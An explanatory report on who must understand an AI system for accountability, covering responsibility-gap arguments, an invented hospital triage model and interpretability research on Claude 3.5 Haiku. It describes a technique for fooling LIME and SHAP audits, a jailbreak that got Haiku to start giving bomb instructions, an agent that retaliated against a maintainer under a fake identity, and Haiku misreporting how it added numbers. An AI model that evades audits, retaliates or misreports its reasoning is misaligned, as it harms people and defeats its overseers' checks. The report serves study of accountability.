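# Who needs to understand an AI system for accountability to be real

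## What accountability means and what there is to understand

Accountability for artificial intelligence concerns who must answer when an AI system contributes to a harm, such as when a hospital puts a patient in the wrong queue, a bank refuses credit for no good reason, or a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. Most such systems use machine learning, in which engineers run a program that adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs fit a large set of examples, rather than writing out the rules for the task. The resulting model can work well even if nobody, including its builders, can fully explain its outputs. When something goes wrong, courts, regulators and injured people still want an explanation, and often want someone to pay for the harm. What they can get depends partly on what each person involved understood about the system or could have found out.

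### Accountability, blame and compensation

Scholars of AI accountability often borrow a definition from research on the European Union. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he narrowed it to a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor, which can be one official or a whole organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which can be a court, an audit office, a superior or a parliament, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

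The consequences can include fines, criminal penalties, civil remedies or a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to act. But according to Bovens, consequences must be possible, or the actor is only providing information. He does not count transparency as accountability either, because an organisation can publish everything without any particular body scrutinising it.

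The actor in this relationship needs to know what its system did in order to report on it, and the forum needs to understand the report in order to question it and judge it well. In large organisations, outsiders also struggle to work out who contributed what, which is known as the problem of many hands. A court can get round this by treating the organisation as a single actor. Bovens thinks it is morally better to judge each individual on their actual contribution, but that requires knowing far more about who did what.

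Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the definition with the AI system itself as the actor and finds that in too many cases nobody can question the AI, discuss its actions with it or sanction it. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, note that AI systems lack the legal personhood that a real actor needs. The actors must therefore be people and organisations, who have to explain their own conduct in building, buying, approving or supervising the system.

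Blame is narrower than accountability. To blame a party is to judge that it did wrong and could have known and done better. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in splitting blame into causation and fault, meaning that the party caused the harm and did so through a faulty action. Compensation is payment owed to someone who was harmed, and the law can require it with or without blame. The maker of a defective product may have to pay even if nobody has shown that it was careless. Cooper and colleagues point out that a society may also hold a party accountable because it has the money to pay or is in a position to explain, whether or not it was directly responsible. An injured person might therefore win compensation from a company that understood its system as well as anyone could.

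### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that people are morally responsible for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with an example. John presses a button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. Nobody forced John, so he had control. But if he thought the button was a light switch, or did not know Mary was there, it seems wrong to blame him. To be blameworthy, he would have to be aware of what he was doing, its moral significance and its possible consequences. Some philosophers add that he must have believed he had an alternative. For the consequences, many think it is enough that the harm was reasonably foreseeable, even if John did not foresee it.

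Ignorance does not always excuse what someone does. John may have thrown away the instruction booklet unread, or walked past a sign about the treadmill. Most philosophers hold that he can still be blamed if his ignorance is itself blameworthy, though they disagree about when it is. On a strict view, he must have known he was doing wrong when he threw the booklet away. If he didn't know, the same question arises about an earlier moment. This view implies that few people are blameworthy for anything.

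AI can make the knowledge condition hard to meet because of its *opacity*, which means that people cannot explain a system's outputs even when they can inspect its code and numbers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) draws on Aristotle, who includes the instrument among the things a person can be ignorant of. A judge who relies on a computer's estimate of reoffending, without knowing how the program reached it, does not know her instrument, and so in a sense does not know what she is doing. The developers may not know how the program reached it either. If nobody meets the condition, there may be a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which it seems that someone should be responsible but no one fairly can be. Coeckelbergh also argues that explanation matters for the sake of the person affected by the decision.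 The defendant can rightfully ask the judge for her reasons, and she fails him if she cannot give them.

How serious the threat is depends on how much a person has to know about an instrument. John needs to know that the button starts the treadmill and that Mary is on it, but he does not need to know how the motor works. Similarly, opacity hides an AI system's inner workings but not necessarily its effects, which tests can often reveal. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) argue along similar lines in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that accountability requires the understanding that suits a party's assigned responsibility, together with access to evidence, authority to decide and a chance to respond. An organisation that has a duty to find something out does not necessarily escape responsibility by not knowing it.

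### The parties

If the understanding required depends on the responsibility, it matters who the parties are. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) argues that anyone asking whether a machine learning system is interpretable should also ask "to whom", and describes six roles. *Creators* build or own the system, *operators* give it inputs and receive its outputs, and *executors* make decisions using those outputs. *Decision-subjects* are affected by the decisions, *data-subjects* are the people whose personal data was used in training, and *examiners* audit or investigate the system. One person can have several roles, such as a doctor who enters a patient's details and acts on the result.

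The more familiar names for the parties fit this scheme fairly well:

| Party | What the party does | Role according to Tomsett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer ("provider" in EU law) | Builds the system | Creator |
| Deployer | Puts the system to use in its own work | No separate role; its senior staff may be executors |
| Operator | Runs or oversees the system while it works | Operator, and often executor too |
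| Commander | Decides on a military attack with the system's output in hand | Executor |
| Auditor | Examines the system or an incident from outside and reports | Examiner |
| Court | Judges conduct and can order punishment or payment | Examiner |
| Person affected | Lives with the result | Decision-subject |

The commander's row comes from one of the researchers' own scenarios, in which military analysts operate a system that helps to recognise a target, a mission commander gives the order to engage, and a tribunal may later scrutinise the order. The researchers expected the commander to want explanations of particular outputs and to have little use for the system's inner workings, whereas examiners would need both. They based this judgement on imagined scenarios and did not test it on commanders or tribunals.

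Auditors and courts share a role in the table but have different aims. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes accident investigators, who try to prevent further accidents, from lawyers and courts, who try to settle liability.

The deployer deserves its own row because knowledge can get lost between the developer and the operator. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that advises emergency doctors on stroke patients. After the hospitals upgrade their scanners, the provider retrains the model. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the advice changes for some elderly patients. Four days later, a hospital doctor who has not heard of the change keeps a patient under observation when the patient should have gone to a specialist centre, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can prove that the system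 stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can prove that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can prove that the doctor had usable knowledge of the change. The paper proposes that the provider show clinicians a short on-screen notice whenever the system's behaviour shifts past a set threshold, and keep a much fuller record for auditors.

### Five kinds of understanding

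A party can understand some things about an AI system without understanding others. This report uses its own list of these things: *purpose and limits*, *measured behaviour*, *the record of an event*, *the reasons for one output* and *internal mechanism*.

An invented example has all five. A company sells hospitals a model for sorting patients who arrive in the emergency department. A nurse enters 30 items, such as age, temperature and heart rate. The model returns a score between 0 and 1, meant to be the chance that the patient needs urgent treatment. If the score is 0.30 or higher, the screen shows "urgent" and a doctor comes within ten minutes; otherwise the patient waits.

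The instructions set out the model's purpose and limits. It is for adult patients, it advises a nurse who may overrule it, and the company has never tested it on pregnant women. A hospital that used the model on children would be at fault even if it knew nothing about how the model worked.

Measured behaviour comes from tests. The company ran the model on the records of 10,000 past patients, of whom 500 had turned out to need urgent care. The model flagged 460 of the 500 and missed 40, or 8%. It also flagged 950 of the 9,500 others, so only about one alarm in three was right. The miss rate was well above average for urgent patients taking beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart. The model missed 15 of these 60 patients, or 25%, compared with 25 of the other 440, or about 6%.

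Suppose a patient comes to harm and the hospital pulls the record. A man of 71 arrived at 02:14. At 02:16 the nurse entered a temperature of 38.4°C, a heart rate of 88, fast breathing and low blood pressure. Version 3.2 of the model gave a score of 0.21, the screen showed "routine", and the nurse accepted the advice nine seconds later. At 05:40 the man collapsed with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Without the record, nobody could establish whether the model failed to flag him or the nurse overruled a warning. Such a record has to exist before anyone needs it. Tomsett and colleagues note that an investigator who wants to re-run a past decision needs the system to respond as it did at the time, which can take substantial resources to arrange if the model keeps changing.

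The reasons for one output, here a score of 0.21, are the inputs that pushed the score up or down. The average patient scores 0.05. The man's breathing added 0.10, his blood pressure 0.08, his temperature 0.07 and his age 0.05, which makes 0.35, enough for a doctor. His normal heart rate lowered the score by 0.14, to 0.21. When an engineer re-runs the case with a heart rate of 118, the score is above 0.30. The man was taking a beta-blocker, which held his heart rate down despite the infection, and medicines are not among the 30 items.

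This explains the score but does not justify it. McDermid and colleagues make the general point that a technical method can show which features influenced the result, but a justification has to go back to the people who chose the data and trained the model. In the triage case, someone left medicines off the form. Someone may also have seen the 25% figure. If the company knew the figure and kept it out of the instructions, that suggests the company is at fault. If the instructions gave the figure and the hospital never told its nurses, that suggests the hospital is at fault. If nobody looked at patients on beta-blockers separately, the question is whether somebody should have.

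None of that requires understanding the internal mechanism, the computation that turned 30 inputs into a score of 0.21. The model is a small neural network with 46,601 adjustable numbers. Between the inputs and the score, it has two layers of 200 simple calculating units each. Understanding the mechanism would mean knowing what those units compute together and why a calm heart rate outweighs so many signs of infection. That knowledge could matter a good deal, because it might reveal, before any patient with a pacemaker collapses, that these patients run the same risk.

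### Why people can inspect a network and still not understand it

Some AI systems are opaque only because they are kept secret or because their users lack training. *No One to Blame* (2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque because a company is protecting its property or has strategic reasons to hide them from systems that are inherently hard to explain. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that a system experts can understand may still be opaque to the soldier who uses it. Disclosure can address secrecy, and training can address some of the remaining opacity. But *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) cites the finding that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair.

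Even with full access to a neural network, it is difficult to understand why it produced a given result. Each unit in the triage model multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the total on if it is positive. Someone with a calculator could repeat every step for the man with sepsis and arrive at 0.21, but still not know why his heart rate counted for so much. Engineers did not choose the weights. Training began with random weights and repeatedly adjusted them to reduce errors on past patients. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, people therefore specify "how models learn, but not what they learn". The weights have no labels such as "infection". One unit may respond to several unrelated things, and one medical idea may be spread across dozens of units. Researchers have developed interpretability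 methods to recover this structure, but the results can depend on the analyst's choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied one software library to GPT-2 small, a tiny language model by current standards, under thousands of defensible combinations of settings. The most common explanation placed the source of a single behaviour in the model's early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

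## The argument that no one is responsible for a machine no one can predict

The idea that AI creates responsibility gaps goes back to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which argued that if a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for what it does. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007, and other philosophers have been replying to both ever since.

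### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts with ordinary machines, whose manufacturers set out in a manual what the machine will do. An operator who runs the machine according to the manual takes over control of it and responsibility for the results. If the machine does something outside the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

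Machines that learn do not fit this scheme. One of his examples is a set of lifts in an office tower that adapt to the building's traffic. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer can reply that the system has changed its own settings since installation, so the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent this particular wait. Set out in steps, the argument is:

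1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. Nobody has enough control over a machine whose behaviour they cannot predict.
3. Nobody can predict the behaviour of a machine that learns while it works.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for what such a machine does.

He adds that society will not give these machines up, because simpler programs cannot explore planets, control traffic or diagnose disease. If he is right, there will be more and more harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject a premise or show that the conclusion matters less than it seems to.

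### Predicting a learning machine

Matthias describes how programmers gradually lose insight into the systems they build. A programmer who writes every line can inspect the program and correct it. With a neural network, she can only run test cases and observe the output. With reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, the system may keep changing in use, so test results go out of date, and some errors are part of how it learns.

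But a company can use tests to predict how often a model will fail for a given group of patients. The triage model in the earlier example does not learn while it works, so version 3.2 treats the same patient the same way on every shift. The company could have predicted that the model would miss about one in four urgent patients on beta-blockers, though not that it would miss a particular man of 71 at 02:16.

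Matthias rejects this reply in a footnote. Even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, he writes, the figure doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help settle who is responsible. Requiring a guarantee seems too demanding. A surgeon knows that some of her patients will get infections but can't say which ones, and she is still at fault if she doesn't wash her hands. Many philosophers, as noted above, require only that the harm was reasonably foreseeable. Matthias has a better case when a system keeps learning, since last month's error rate may not hold next month. Even then, the manufacturer knows that the system will change, and can keep testing it or limit how far its settings move.

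### Control without prediction

People control many things they cannot predict. A dog owner does not know what her dog will chase next, but she can keep it on a lead. Engineers can do much the same with machines. The lift manufacturer could add a fixed rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes, whatever the learned program would otherwise do. In another of Matthias's examples, an imaginary version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child. A speed limit might have prevented the injury even if nobody had foreseen the galloping.

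Limits like these do not always work. No simple rule stops a diagnostic system from being wrong about a patient. Human supervision can also fail, because the machine has better information than its supervisor or acts too quickly. Coeckelbergh gives the example of an automated missile defence system, which has to respond before any human could decide. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments", which would at least separate problems of knowledge from problems of control.

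If nobody can supervise or limit the machine, people still control whether to build it and put it to use.

### Blame for releasing the machine

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle that she can neither predict nor control. She makes no effort to identify or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. Königs thinks she is plainly to blame, because she did not take reasonable care. He concludes that responsibility gaps can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. If anything, the vehicle's unpredictability makes her conduct worse, because she knew about it and so had reason to be careful.

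Matthias partly concedes this. In another footnote, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers, but he calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. Responsibility for selling the lifts is indeed different from responsibility for the half-hour wait, but for most purposes it seems to be enough. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, go further and deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, either a harm is blameless or somebody, such as a designer, a manufacturer or a regulator, is indirectly to blame for it.

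Not knowing about a danger is a poor excuse for a developer that had a duty to find out, as it was for John, who threw away the treadmill's instruction booklet. How much a developer has to find out depends partly on what others in its field have already learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) discusses a programmer who released a computer worm, a program that copies itself, when worms were still new. It spread much faster than he expected. Nobody would accept his surprise as an excuse today, but at the time it was less clear that he had been negligent. By now, a developer can hardly claim to be surprised when its model does badly on a group of patients it never tested the model on.

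Some philosophers doubt that negligent people deserve blame, since they did not realise they were doing wrong. Königs replies that if this is true, people who are negligent with any machine are blameless, whether or not the machine is autonomous.

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) prove a theorem that relies on much the same idea as Matthias's argument. They model groups in which people and AI agents influence each other, and set four conditions for assigning responsibility to individuals. Two of the conditions are that nobody bears more responsibility than they could foresee and that the shares add up to the whole. If the AI agents are autonomous enough and there is a feedback loop between people and agents, no scheme can meet all four conditions, however much auditing or transparency there is. As a rough illustration, if three people could each foresee a fifth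 of what happened, together they can bear at most three fifths of the responsibility, which leaves at least two fifths unassigned.

The theorem matters for real cases only if its conditions are the right ones. Königs describes an engineer who foresaw very little because she did not try, and he thinks she is still to blame. Some losses are also nobody's fault, so the shares of responsibility probably do not always have to add up to the whole.

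### The harms that remain

Königs does not rule out a responsibility gap when a developer tests its machine thoroughly, limits what it can do and warns its customers, and the machine still hurts someone. But he asks those who believe in such gaps to name conduct that is blameless with an autonomous machine but would be blameworthy with an ordinary one. He thinks nobody has yet done so.

He also doubts that such gaps would do much harm. Careless people could still fairly be blamed, punished or made to pay, so people would still have a reason to be careful, despite the usual worry that they would take less care. Matthias's own work contains a precedent for harms that nobody's carelessness caused. When a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, through no fault of his own, society holds nobody responsible and shares the cost. Taxes and insurance already spread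 the cost of accidents in this way.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call this kind of view *deflationism*. They discuss a version by Simpson and Müller, who compare AI with bridges. Society accepts that a bridge occasionally collapses even when everyone has taken reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that bridges have established standards of care, and that the comparison assumes similar standards can be set for AI, which lawyers are debating.

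The lack of a standard is a serious problem. The company that sells the triage model does not know how many groups of patients it has to test separately, and a court will struggle to decide whether the company tested enough. But this problem differs from the one Matthias described, and regulators and professional bodies can address it.

Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Königs had anticipated a similar objection, and says that if a gap is a problem by definition, then his claim is that there are no gaps. Their disagreement is therefore largely about what "gap" means. According to the survey *Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher thinks that when every available choice will harm someone, it can be better to let a machine choose, even if nobody is then responsible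 for the result, partly because this spares people the anguish of choosing.

The reason people cannot hold anyone accountable sometimes has little to do with prediction. *No One to Blame* examines an incident involving OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, in which an agent retaliated against the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person behind it. The maintainer needed to know whose agent it was rather than how it worked.

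### Four gaps and what would close them

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias described only one of at least four gaps, and that learning machines are not the only cause. The case of Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, supports them. In the 1980s, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom eventually died. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and overconfidence. The machine did not learn, yet the researchers who analysed the accidents still found it hard to blame any one person.

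The four gaps are:

- *Culpability*: nobody can fairly take the blame for a harm. This is the gap that Matthias had in mind.
- *Moral accountability*: people who use AI cannot explain their own conduct to others who ask about it.
- *Public accountability*: citizens cannot get an explanation for what a public body has decided.
- *Active responsibility*: people who build or use AI do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

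Different kinds of understanding would help with each. The examples below come from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, and the last column applies the five kinds of understanding introduced earlier.

| Gap | Example | Understanding that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented | Measured behaviour, to make harm foreseeable; the record of the event, to show who did what |
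| Moral accountability | A doctor who cannot explain an AI-assisted diagnosis to a patient | The reasons for that output |
| Public accountability | A contractor that cannot or will not explain errors in a state's welfare software | Purpose and limits, including how programmers turned the law into software; the reasons for the decision |
| Active responsibility | A manager who sincerely believes that harm to users is not her concern | Purpose and limits, and measured behaviour, though she also needs to accept the duty |

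Understanding the internal mechanism might lead to better tests or more reliable explanations, but it does not seem directly necessary for closing any of the four gaps. Understanding is also not always enough. Officials who once decided welfare cases in person have lost much of their discretion to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies. A citizen may need a right to see the contractor's documents more than a new method of explaining models. Soldiers who know exactly what the law requires of them may still misuse a weapon because of poor training or pressure from their superiors.

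The survey *Responsibility Gaps* objects that treating these four gaps as parts of one problem is confusing, since a solution to one can leave the others untouched. For example, a rule requiring explainable AI could help citizens get answers from public bodies and still leave nobody to blame for a harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would accept the example, because they too warn against expecting technical fixes to settle everything. They still want to address the gaps together, by designing systems to remain under meaningful human control.

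### Blame and compensation

Matthias says early on that he will not usually distinguish moral from legal responsibility, and he includes liability in legal responsibility. His argument therefore seems to show that injured people will have no one to blame and no one to compensate them.

*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes who is to blame when an AI system causes harm from who has to compensate the victim. According to the paper, the two questions require different information, and answering one doesn't settle the other. Königs likewise treats the moral duty to pay for damage as separate from blame, and suggests that it may be just to make someone blameless pay.

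In the triage case, blame depends on who saw the 25% miss rate, or should have seen it. The evidence for that is in test reports, emails and meeting minutes, which people can read even though the network is opaque.

Whether the man's family is compensated depends on the liability rule. Under a rule that makes a seller pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness, the family would not have to show who knew about the miss rate. They would have to show that the model was defective and that the defect harmed him, which would require the record of the night and probably some evidence about how the model treats similar patients. They would also have to show that an earlier examination would have helped, which is a medical question. If they had to prove what in the model went wrong, its opacity could well make that difficult. So someone might still have to pay even if Matthias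 were right that nobody is to blame. The family might also have trouble proving its claim when someone is clearly to blame.

### Whether accuracy is enough

Some philosophers think nobody needs to explain an AI system's outputs as long as the system is reliable enough. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) sets out three versions of this view and argues against it.

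London (2019) argues from medicine, where doctors have often used effective treatments without knowing why they worked. If a hospital chose a less accurate system because it was easier to explain, some patients would suffer missed diagnoses or unnecessary tests. Durán and Jongsma (2021) hold that doctors are justified in trusting a system's results if a reliable process produces them. On their view, a program that judged criminality from photographs of faces would not count as reliable even if it scored well on tests, because experts know that faces are no guide to criminality. In response to the worry that opaque systems might discriminate, Krishnan (2020) argues that people can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups, without explaining the model.

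The triage example partly supports Krishnan. The company could find the 25% miss rate by counting, but it would need more than counting to learn that the calm heart rate was causing the misses, or that it should add medicines to the form.

Buijsman similarly argues that knowing the reasoning behind a decision helps people correct mistakes. Someone who contests a decision may accept all the facts but dispute the reasoning, which she cannot do without knowing it. An organisation can also avoid repeating a mistake more easily if it knows the cause. He adds that an accurate model does not guarantee accurate final decisions, because several experiments have found that people often ignore good advice from a machine or follow bad advice. He concedes that if an opaque system still led to better results, there would be no objection to it on grounds of outcomes. But he thinks people also have a claim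 to present their case and to steer their own lives, whatever the outcomes.

Taken strictly, this would rule out neural networks in high-stakes work, since Buijsman thinks that nobody can yet explain them properly. He therefore proposes that people must be able to explain the final decision, which does not always require explaining the model. He describes a system for suspected sepsis that suggests possible diagnoses and further tests instead of predicting whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor then bases the diagnosis on the test results and can explain it without mentioning the AI. At one health insurer, a model automatically approves straightforward claims and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without its help and can explain any rejection.

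The hospital could use its triage model in a similar way, by letting it move patients up the queue but never down. A nurse would assess everyone the model had not flagged, without seeing a score. She might still have sent the man with sepsis to the waiting room, and the arrangement would take more of her time. But she would have made the judgement herself and could explain it.

This approach has some weak points. Buijsman acknowledges that the sepsis system works as intended only if doctors can still recognise when it has failed to suggest an important test. The insurer's employees may guess that a claim has reached them because the model gave it a low score. The approach also needs a competent person to make the decision, and there may not be one. Another of Matthias's examples is a system that detects lung cancer in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. It rarely misses a cancer,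 but it is more likely to raise a false alarm. Matthias says that having an expert check every result would defeat the purpose, because the clinic uses the system where no expert is available. The clinic could still treat a positive result as a reason to send the patient to a hospital for more tests. Patients in a remote area might find the journey difficult, but a doctor could then explain the diagnosis. Buijsman describes a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that used AI in roughly this way, alongside a radiologist.

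### What the person affected can ask for

Most of these arguments concern what someone must know to be responsible. Coeckelbergh's example of the judge and the defendant also concerns the person others must answer to, whom he calls the "patient" of responsibility. On his view, the duty to give this person reasons is separate from the decision-maker's own need to know what she is doing. This duty would therefore remain even if the system were highly reliable, nobody had been careless and the victim had already received compensation.

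Coeckelbergh assumes that AI systems lack the freedom and consciousness that responsibility requires, so people must be responsible instead. Assigning that responsibility can be difficult when many people and components have contributed over several years. In an aircraft, for instance, a faulty sensor may send bad data to software that otherwise works. He therefore stresses that organisations should be able to trace who did what, and when.

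To explain to the man's family why he waited more than three hours, the hospital needs the record of that night and the reasons for his score, including the effect of the beta-blocker. The hospital could truthfully tell them that the model catches 92% of urgent patients, but that would not explain his wait.

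## What developers can see inside their own models

A hospital that wants to know why a model gave a patient a particular score has to ask the model's developer. The developer has the weights, the training data and the test results, and can rerun the same case as often as it likes. If the developer can't explain an output, a nurse or a judge probably can't either.

*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes shallow opacity, which comes from secrecy, from standard opacity, in which the experts do not know how the system reached its output, and deep opacity, in which they could not find out even with their best efforts. The developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, face at least standard opacity. Anthropic, which makes Claude, acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how its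 models do most of what they do. Whether the opacity is deep depends on how much research can uncover.

### Explaining an output from its inputs

Developers can often learn something about an output without looking inside the network. *Feature attribution* methods give each input a share of the result, as in the triage example, where a normal heart rate took 0.14 off the man's score. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, change or remove some inputs, run the altered cases through the model and measure the effect on the output.

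In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could exploit this. Altered cases often look unlike any real person, because the method changes one detail without changing others that normally go with it. The researchers built a program that judged real defendants by their race but switched to an irrelevant input when it detected an altered case. LIME's explanations pointed to the irrelevant input, and SHAP's often did too, so an examiner who relied on them could have cleared a racist program.

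Other researchers have since made the trick harder by generating more realistic altered cases. Honest analysts can still reach conflicting explanations, as Mahale did with GPT-2 small. Feature attribution is also less useful for a language model, whose input may be thousands of words long. A developer may learn that a word mattered without learning what the model did with it, so some researchers have tried to trace the computation itself.

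### How circuit tracing works

In March 2025, Anthropic published a detailed attempt to see inside a model that its customers were using. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024.

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one new token at a time. The text passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. One part, called *attention*, moves information from one position in the text to another. The other processes the information at each position using neurons, which are simple calculating units like those in the triage model. These neurons also have mixed roles, so a researcher learns little from a list of the active ones.

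The researchers therefore trained a second network, with 30 million units called *features*, to stand in for Haiku's neurons. At each layer, the features receive the same information as the neurons and are trained to reproduce the neurons' output. Training reduced the sum of two quantities: the squared difference between the real output and the copy, and a penalty that grows as more features become active. The penalty keeps the number of active features low, at about 235 per token. Many features have a recognisable meaning. One may be active on text about Texas, and another just before the model names a capital city. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it. Replacing the neurons with the features gives the *replacement model*.

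The copy is imperfect, with an error of about 22% for Haiku by the researchers' measure. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best copy predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore hold the attention patterns at their values in the original model and add a correction wherever the features' output differs from the neurons'. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the corrections.

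The *attribution graph* maps how this repaired model processes one prompt. Its points are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections and the most likely next tokens. Each line shows how much one point adds to or subtracts from another. Between two features, that amount is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight of the connection.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for "ends in 6" has an activity of 3 and connects to a later feature with a weight of 0.4, so it adds 1.2 to that feature's input. A feature for "ends in 9" has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.5, so it adds 1, for a total of 2.2. If the later feature's threshold is 2, it becomes active only when both digits are present.

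Even a short prompt can produce a diagram with millions of lines. A program removes the points and lines that matter least to the output, typically keeping a tenth of the points and losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. The diagram can still have hundreds of points and tens of thousands of lines, so researchers group similar features by hand until it is readable.

The diagram is only a hypothesis, because the replacement model may reach the same output by a different route than the original. Researchers test it by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model. For example, when given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku completes it with "Austin", and the diagram shows an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

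### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Children learn to add 36 and 59 by adding the last digits, carrying the one and then adding the tens. The graph for Haiku shows the model instead working out the rough size of the answer and its last digit in parallel. For the size, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. For the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is Haiku's answer.

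When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as though both numbers had ended in 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should likewise have produced 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such exact numbers. There is better evidence that the model computes the last digit and the approximate size on separate paths, since interfering with the last digit mostly preserved the size estimate, and the last digit did not change when they interfered with the size.

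The researchers also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the answer in that conversation too, they found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through repeated adjustments to its weights, and nothing made its explanations match its method.

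Haiku's explanation is correct as arithmetic but wrong about how the model got the answer, so checking the sum would not expose the error. An organisation that asks its model to justify a decision may receive good reasons that did not influence the decision. People's accounts of their own thinking can be unreliable too, and Müller cites an argument that critics apply a double standard to machines. But a company that offers its model's account as evidence is vouching for that account and should have another way to check it.

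Tracing can also reveal connections that a developer would not think to test. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems, including in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and the model correctly gave 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model gave 1998. A developer who found a fault in how a model adds would therefore have reason to check its citations too.

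### What the graphs leave out

Because the method holds attention fixed, it can show what information moved between positions in the text but not why. In one test, Haiku was given three options for the year the Second World War ended and correctly chose B. The graph traced the answer to the option labelled B, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year.

The graphs also normally show only active features. This is a problem for accountability because many harms are omissions, like the triage model's failure to flag the man with sepsis. Lindsey and colleagues encountered this problem when studying a trick prompt that got Haiku to spell out "bomb" from the initials of other words and then start giving instructions. The graph showed where the words came from, but not why the features for refusing harmful requests had stayed inactive. The researchers suspected that the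 model had not connected the word "bomb" with the request for instructions. To test this, they activated a "make a bomb" feature earlier and found that doing so could make the model refuse immediately.

Sometimes the corrections hide nearly everything. When the researchers scrambled the spelling of a request for malicious software, almost every point on the scrambled words was a correction, so they could not trace why Haiku had refused.

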